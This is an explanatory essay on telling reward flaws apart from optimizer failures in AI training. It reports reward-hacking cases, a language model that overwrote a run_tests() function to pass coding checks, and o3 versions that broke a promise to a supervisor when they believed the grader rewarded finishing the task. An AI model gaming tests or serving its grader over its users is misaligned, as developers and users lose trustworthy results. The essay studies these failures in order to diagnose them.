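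Adding behaviour points to correctness points could favour the worse agent. Suppose the first agent is right 27% of the time and earns 0.1 for its behaviour, for a total of 0.37. The second is right 20% of the time and earns 0.3 for behaviour, for a total of 0.50. To remedy this, Verma multiplied the behaviour points by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and about 0.73 for a fully correct one. The first agent would then earn 0.29 and the second 0.24.

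Verma also doubled the maximum answer length, in case answers were being cut off, but training collapsed again. Agents trained with the new reward did better than one trained with the plain sum, which is evidence that the reward caused the loss of accuracy.

The evidence that the reward caused the collapse is weaker. In the later comparison, the agent trained on the plain sum got worse but did not collapse, while an agent rewarded only for correctness did collapse. By then, the training setup included a method for controlling entropy, so the optimizer may have contributed to the first collapse. Under the plain sum, an agent could increase its reward by making a bad trade between correctness and behavior, but the best policy would presumably still be to answer correctly and behave well.

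The size of the fall is uncertain too. Many of Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each dataset. If these figures come from six such sets, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so the fall of 6.9 points could be partly due to chance.

### What catalogues of reward hacking leave out

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. The paper sorts 12 of the cases by whether the agent exploited a flawed reward or score, or a flaw in the environment, such as a bug in a physics simulator.

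They acknowledge that the line between a flawed environment and a flawed reward is fuzzy. In one of their examples, agents training to fight battles in the game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area they controlled, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The case counts as a flawed environment because the researchers changed the area's boundary, but it would have counted as a flawed reward if they had added a penalty for leaving.

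Both groups place the fault in the task that the designers set up, and in some cases that is clearly right. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored about 20% more than human players. Its developers report that finishing the course normally could not have earned as much, so the agent had found a better way to maximize the score.

In a different kind of case, a Minecraft agent found a glitch that gave it the reward for crafting an item without producing anything it could use. It therefore had no working crafting table and could not make the better tools that earned further rewards. A model that had first learned from the opening minutes of human games avoided this trap under the same reward. Dharna and colleagues note that the glitch leads to a much lower total score. The loophole was in the reward, but an optimizer that explored better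 would have abandoned it, as in the grid with two pits.

Measurement error may explain part of another case. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal, but some of the circuits instead amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The score depended on a 2-millisecond sample, over which the amplified signal looked stable. A longer sample would have exposed the instability without changing what the researchers wanted to measure.

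A collection like this can show that a kind of failure happens in many fields, but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising occurred. It also can't show whether rewards or optimizers cause more failures, because the two have very different chances of being included. A reward hack gets a high score in a strange way, which makes a good story, whereas a failed optimizer usually gets a low score, which researchers treat as a bug and fix. If 100 runs failed because of the reward and 300 because of the optimizer, and researchers wrote up 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, the collection would contain ten reward failures and three optimizer failures.

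Reward hacking is also easier to recognize than an optimizer's failure, which adds to the imbalance. A strange behaviour with a high score immediately looks like reward hacking, but few anecdotes include the better-scoring policy that would reveal that the optimizer failed.

Verma's book avoids part of this problem by recording runs that failed, though they all come from a single project. In its catalogue of failures, Verma concludes that the optimizer "is rarely the problem" and blames six other causes, including the data, the reward, the software and the settings. But the software faults include padding tokens that enter the loss, averages that favour certain answer lengths, and new weights that never reach the inference engine. These faults change the update or the samples but not the reward, so they are optimizer-side errors.

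## How to tell the causes apart in a given failure

Training curves rarely identify the cause of a failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes two different problems that leave the curves looking healthy. When a model games its reward model, the loss falls and the reward rises as usual, and only a check against real human preferences would reveal the problem. A bug in TRL, an open-source training library, produced wrong gradients throughout the affected runs, yet the loss still fell and the models seemed to improve. No one noticed the bug until a contributor compared the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3.

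Finding the cause of a failure requires tests whose results depend on whether the reward or the optimizer caused it. The tests that take the least compute need no new training.

### Quick checks

Verma recommends asking six questions before changing the algorithm:

- Did the starting model solve almost none or almost all of the training problems? If so, most groups of answers have no contrast to learn from.
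- Did the training reward rise while task performance fell? Verma takes this as a sign of a bad reward.
- Is the change larger than the usual variation between random seeds?
- Did the reward stay flat without any error message? The software may be failing to pass new weights to the inference engine.
- Did a healthy run die suddenly? A full disk or a memory leak can do that.
- Did the run crash at the first step? That usually means a wrong setting.

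Rising reward alongside worsening task performance does not prove that the reward is flawed, because a model that memorizes its training problems can produce the same pattern under a sound reward. Scoring the model on fresh problems with the training reward separates the two cases. If that score has also fallen, the model overfitted its training problems. If it stays high while task performance falls, the reward does not match the task.

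Tests that need new runs take a lot of time and compute, and a developer who has already seen the result can find an explanation for almost any outcome. *FARL* (2026) describes an automated system for designing and debugging reinforcement learning that avoids this by recording, before each comparison, what will change, what will stay the same, the expected effect, the random seeds and the training budget. Suppose a robot touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. If the reward gives too much weight to approaching the object, a new reward should make the robot hold it longer. If the robot cannot see where the target is, better observations should make its movements more directed.

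### What each test predicts

| Test | If the reward is at fault | If the optimizer is at fault | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the winner on fresh samples | Score holds | Score drops if luck chose the winner | Fresh items are harder, or resemble the old ones too closely |
| Score it with an independent gold measure | Gold falls or stalls as reward rises | Gold and reward stall or fall together | The gold measure is noisy or shares the reward's blind spots |
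| Use another optimizer and compare at equal reward | Same bad behaviour | Bad behaviour under only one | Both runs share a starting model |
| Train on random rewards | Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour appears across seeds | One run can drift by chance, and length bias stays hidden |
| Use larger samples or smaller steps | Failure stays or grows | Failure shrinks if noise caused it | A biased update rule does not shrink, and smaller steps mean less training |
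| Search harder under the same scores | Scores rise, quality falls | Scores and quality both rise | More computation may not find higher scores |
| Compare sampler and trainer probabilities | They match | They diverge, often before the reward falls | The trainer may be comparing its probabilities with its own |

A biased update rule can pass several of these tests. The damage still shows up when the model is re-scored on new test items, because they don't change what the model has learned. The rule can also lower the gold score while the reward rises, if it favours outputs that the reward rates no worse. In that case, only changing the optimizer would expose the bias.

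In the last test, the trainer and the engine can nearly agree on each token and still differ greatly on the whole answer. If the trainer's probability for every token of a 1,000-token answer is 0.1% higher than the engine's, its probability for the whole answer is 2.7 times the engine's. Yu and colleagues point out that per-token importance weights adjust for the choice of the next token, but not for how often the engine reaches that point in the text.

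### The dose-response test

A dose-response test changes the amount of a suspected cause and checks whether the failure changes with it. Chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many test items should halve it. Suppose a team repeats its selection with different numbers of items and compares the winner's score with human review. (These figures are invented.)

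| Test items per candidate | Winner's score minus review score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 points |
| 400 | 25 points |
| 1,600 | 22.5 points |

The figures fit 20 + 100/√n, where n is the number of items. With 100 items, estimation error accounts for 10 points, and the other 20 would remain however many items the team used.

Those 20 points may not come from the reward. If dividing by answer length has taught the model to ramble when it is wrong, larger batches will not help, because they bring each update closer to the average direction, which is biased.

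Testing each candidate on more items reduces noise, but adding candidates increases the optimization pressure on the scoring rule. If the reward is flawed, adding candidates can make the winner worse, as in best-of-n sampling. A team that increases both at once can't tell which change caused the result.

Smaller steps create a similar problem, because halving the learning rate without adding updates leaves the model less trained, and less training makes almost any failure milder, including reward hacking. A fair comparison uses models that have reached the same specified reward.

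A failure that grows with training is also not enough to show that the reward is at fault. In *R²PO* (2026), the training reward checked only that certain formatting tags were present, while the final evaluation allowed each tag only once. Under GRPO, the share of answers with format errors rose from 0.125% at step 100 to 2.75% at step 2,000 and 46.6% at step 3,000. *R²PO* attributes this to the loose reward, which did permit repeated tags. But by this description, repeating a tag earned nothing extra, so the reward does not explain why repetition spread. Repetition may have been more common in correct answers, or the model may have drifted. Training with the same format rule and a different optimizer would help show whether the optimizer was responsible.

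### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a coding model and keeps the version that passes the most tests. Reviewers then judge whether its programs really solve the problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests used to select the model | – | 80% |
| Fresh tests | 60% | 71% |
| Human review | 58% | 52% |

The selection gap is 80 − 71, or 9 points, and the specification gap is 71 − 52, or 19 points. The starting model already had a specification gap of 2 points, so 17 of the 19 arose in training. During training, fresh-test scores rose by 11 points while review scores fell by 6, which is over-optimization.

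With 500 fresh problems and 200 reviewed programs at each stage, the 17-point increase in the gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the gap almost certainly grew. The 6-point fall in review scores has a standard error of about 5 points and could be chance. Using the same problems before and after training would usually make both estimates more precise.

So far, the tests seem the most likely cause. The model may have learned to recognize common test inputs and return the expected outputs. But the gaps only measure where the scores diverge, not why, so the team retrains from the same starting model with a different optimizer. Their conclusion will depend on which of four possible results they get.

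| Fresh tests, second optimizer | Human review, second optimizer | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 52% | The tests are at fault, or something both runs share |
| 71% | 66% | The tests allowed bad programs, but the first optimizer favoured them |
| 78% | 70% | The first optimizer missed better programs that the tests would have rewarded |
| 78% | 44% | The tests are at fault, and the first optimizer had exploited them less |

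With scores of 71% and 66%, the specification gap is only 5 points. The other 14 points could have been avoided while still scoring 71% on the tests. A better reward would also help, because the tests still failed to separate good programs from bad ones.

The team could also train with coin-flip rewards for the same number of updates, using several seeds. If fresh-test scores stay at 60% on average but review scores fall to 50%, the gap has grown by 8 points even though the reward carried no information. Optimizer bias or drift could therefore account for nearly half of the 17 points. The team couldn't assign exactly 8 points to the optimizer and 9 to the tests, because the two effects may not be additive. If review scores instead stay at 58%, clipping and random drift are unlikely causes. Biases from answer length and problem difficulty would still be possible, since training on random rewards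 would not reveal them.

### Training with and without the loophole

When developers suspect a particular loophole, they can close it and train again. A 2025 benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking included this control. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on programming puzzles, and a function called run_tests() checked each answer. In one version of the task, an answer could replace this function by defining its own run_tests().

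Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 updates with the loophole, it cheated on about 79% of held-out problems. Models trained without the loophole cheated on almost none. The algorithm, starting model and puzzles were the same in both cases, so the cheating depended on the loophole.

The optimizer still affected the outcome. A cheat and a correct solution both earned 3.5 points, while an honest failure in the right format earned 0.5. Cheating therefore raised the reward only on problems the model could not solve. Yet in another 14% of answers, the model solved the problem and replaced the test function anyway. In some runs, such answers later became less common as cheating without solving the problem increased.

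Closing only part of a loophole can leave the incentive in place. The researchers also tried a monitor that was right 90% of the time and cancelled the 3 points for correctness whenever it flagged a cheat. A cheat then earned, on average,

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is still more than an honest failure. One of three runs with this monitor ended in widespread cheating. A team that ran it only once could easily have concluded that the penalty worked.

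A run without the loophole is also an imperfect baseline. Models that trained with the loophole and a fully accurate penalty solved more problems than models that never had the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why. Discarding every detected cheat instead of penalizing it left a cheating rate of 0.9%. The filter kept correct answers even when they also replaced the test function, so training could still reinforce that behavior.

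### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a test that can distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that serves its users, even if the two behave identically in training. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points.

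The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. This happened in early trials with models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party. Their behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

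The contrastive test did better on models trained to please a known party. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

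*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, applies the test to honesty in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
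|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On coding-style questions, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions are simply better at learning from documents.

A large grader gap helps predict what a repair will achieve, but it does not show whether the reward or the optimizer produced the tendency. A model that tracks its grader may behave well under a corrected reward and badly wherever it expects a different grader. A model with a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, may keep that habit whatever it believes about grading. A small gap is harder to interpret because the researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and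 mostly short tasks.

### Why attribution can fail

Causes can interact so strongly that dividing the blame between them makes no sense. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of problems (again an invented figure). A better reward or a better optimizer alone reduces this to 5%, and both together reduce it to 3%. Each repair alone removes 35 of the 37 avoidable percentage points, so the two shares add up to nearly twice the total. Jueng's grid with a pit reward of +5 is one example, since either repair alone would have kept the agent out of the pits. Another is the stalled training that Shang and colleagues trace to middling scores for bad outputs.

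Gold scores also contain errors. In one of Verma's comparisons, which used a 30-question mathematics test, one number format scored 6.7 points higher than the other on a single seed. Over four seeds, the other format scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was significant. Swapping the optimizer and comparing one run of each can mislead in the same way.

A gold score can also be accurate but too coarse. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained with a reward model that watches video. The reward model separated successes from failures, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also handled the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, whereas moving the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher. For example, training could raise successes from 20% to 50% and wrong-object failures from 5% to 20%, while other failures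 fell from 75% to 30%. The success rate alone would show only the improvement. *CriticHack* recommends checking how the reward model scores the untrained robot's own failures, which can predict the problem before training starts.

The cause of a failure may be unclear even with complete logs. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 16 types of fault into 768 training runs and tried to identify each type from measurements such as reward, entropy and answer length. Their method's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 85.5% for obvious faults and 42.2% for subtle ones. Faults in how training assigns credit to actions looked much like healthy training. Real failures are probably harder to diagnose, because each of these runs had only one type of fault and used simple arithmetic-style problems, and the researchers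 kept only runs in which the fault had visibly taken effect.

Outsiders can give a deployed model fresh problems and have people judge the answers, but they cannot retrain it with another optimizer or compare its sampler with its trainer. They often cannot measure the selection gap either, because they do not know the score that led the developer to choose that version. Verma recommends storing a short record with every saved model, listing its software versions, random seeds, update settings and raw evaluation results. Publishing these records would let outsiders check some explanations, but not rerun the training. If the weights are open, outsiders can also run the test of beliefs about the grader.

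### Repairs and the cost of a wrong verdict

If luck in selection is the problem, the team should report the fresh score and use more test items per candidate next time. The model may not need fixing. In the worked example, reporting the fresh score would correct the claimed 80% to 71% but would not address the reviewers' complaints.

If the update rule is biased, developers need to correct it and run training again. Li and colleagues list several repairs for a mismatch between sampler and trainer: making both programs add numbers in a fixed order, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, or having the trainer reuse the subnetworks that the inference engine selected. If the search failed, developers need a better search method, provided the gold score rises with the specified score.

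When the reward is bad, the fix is a better reward, or at least less optimization against the existing one. *CriticHack* describes a targeted repair in which the reward model scores each video again after software has put back every object the instruction did not name. Moving the wrong object then no longer counts as progress, and training no longer makes that failure more common.

Blaming the optimizer for a bad reward is usually more dangerous than blaming a sound reward for an optimizer's error. In the worked example, a stronger optimizer might raise fresh-test scores from 71% to 78% while review scores fall from 52% to 44%. Anyone watching only the tests would think the repair had worked. Changing a sound reward wastes time and may introduce new loopholes, but reviewers can usually still see the original failure. It therefore makes sense to check the reward against a gold score before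 making the optimizer stronger.

Automatic repair is still unreliable. After diagnosing their faulty runs, Zhang and colleagues had a language model adjust the training configuration and restart training. The new run's logs looked less abnormal in 46% of cases, but the median case became about 6% more abnormal. For reward faults, 40% of cases improved and the median case became 63% more abnormal. These figures don't measure how well the models solved problems. The language model could change only the training configuration, which may not be enough to repair a broken reward.
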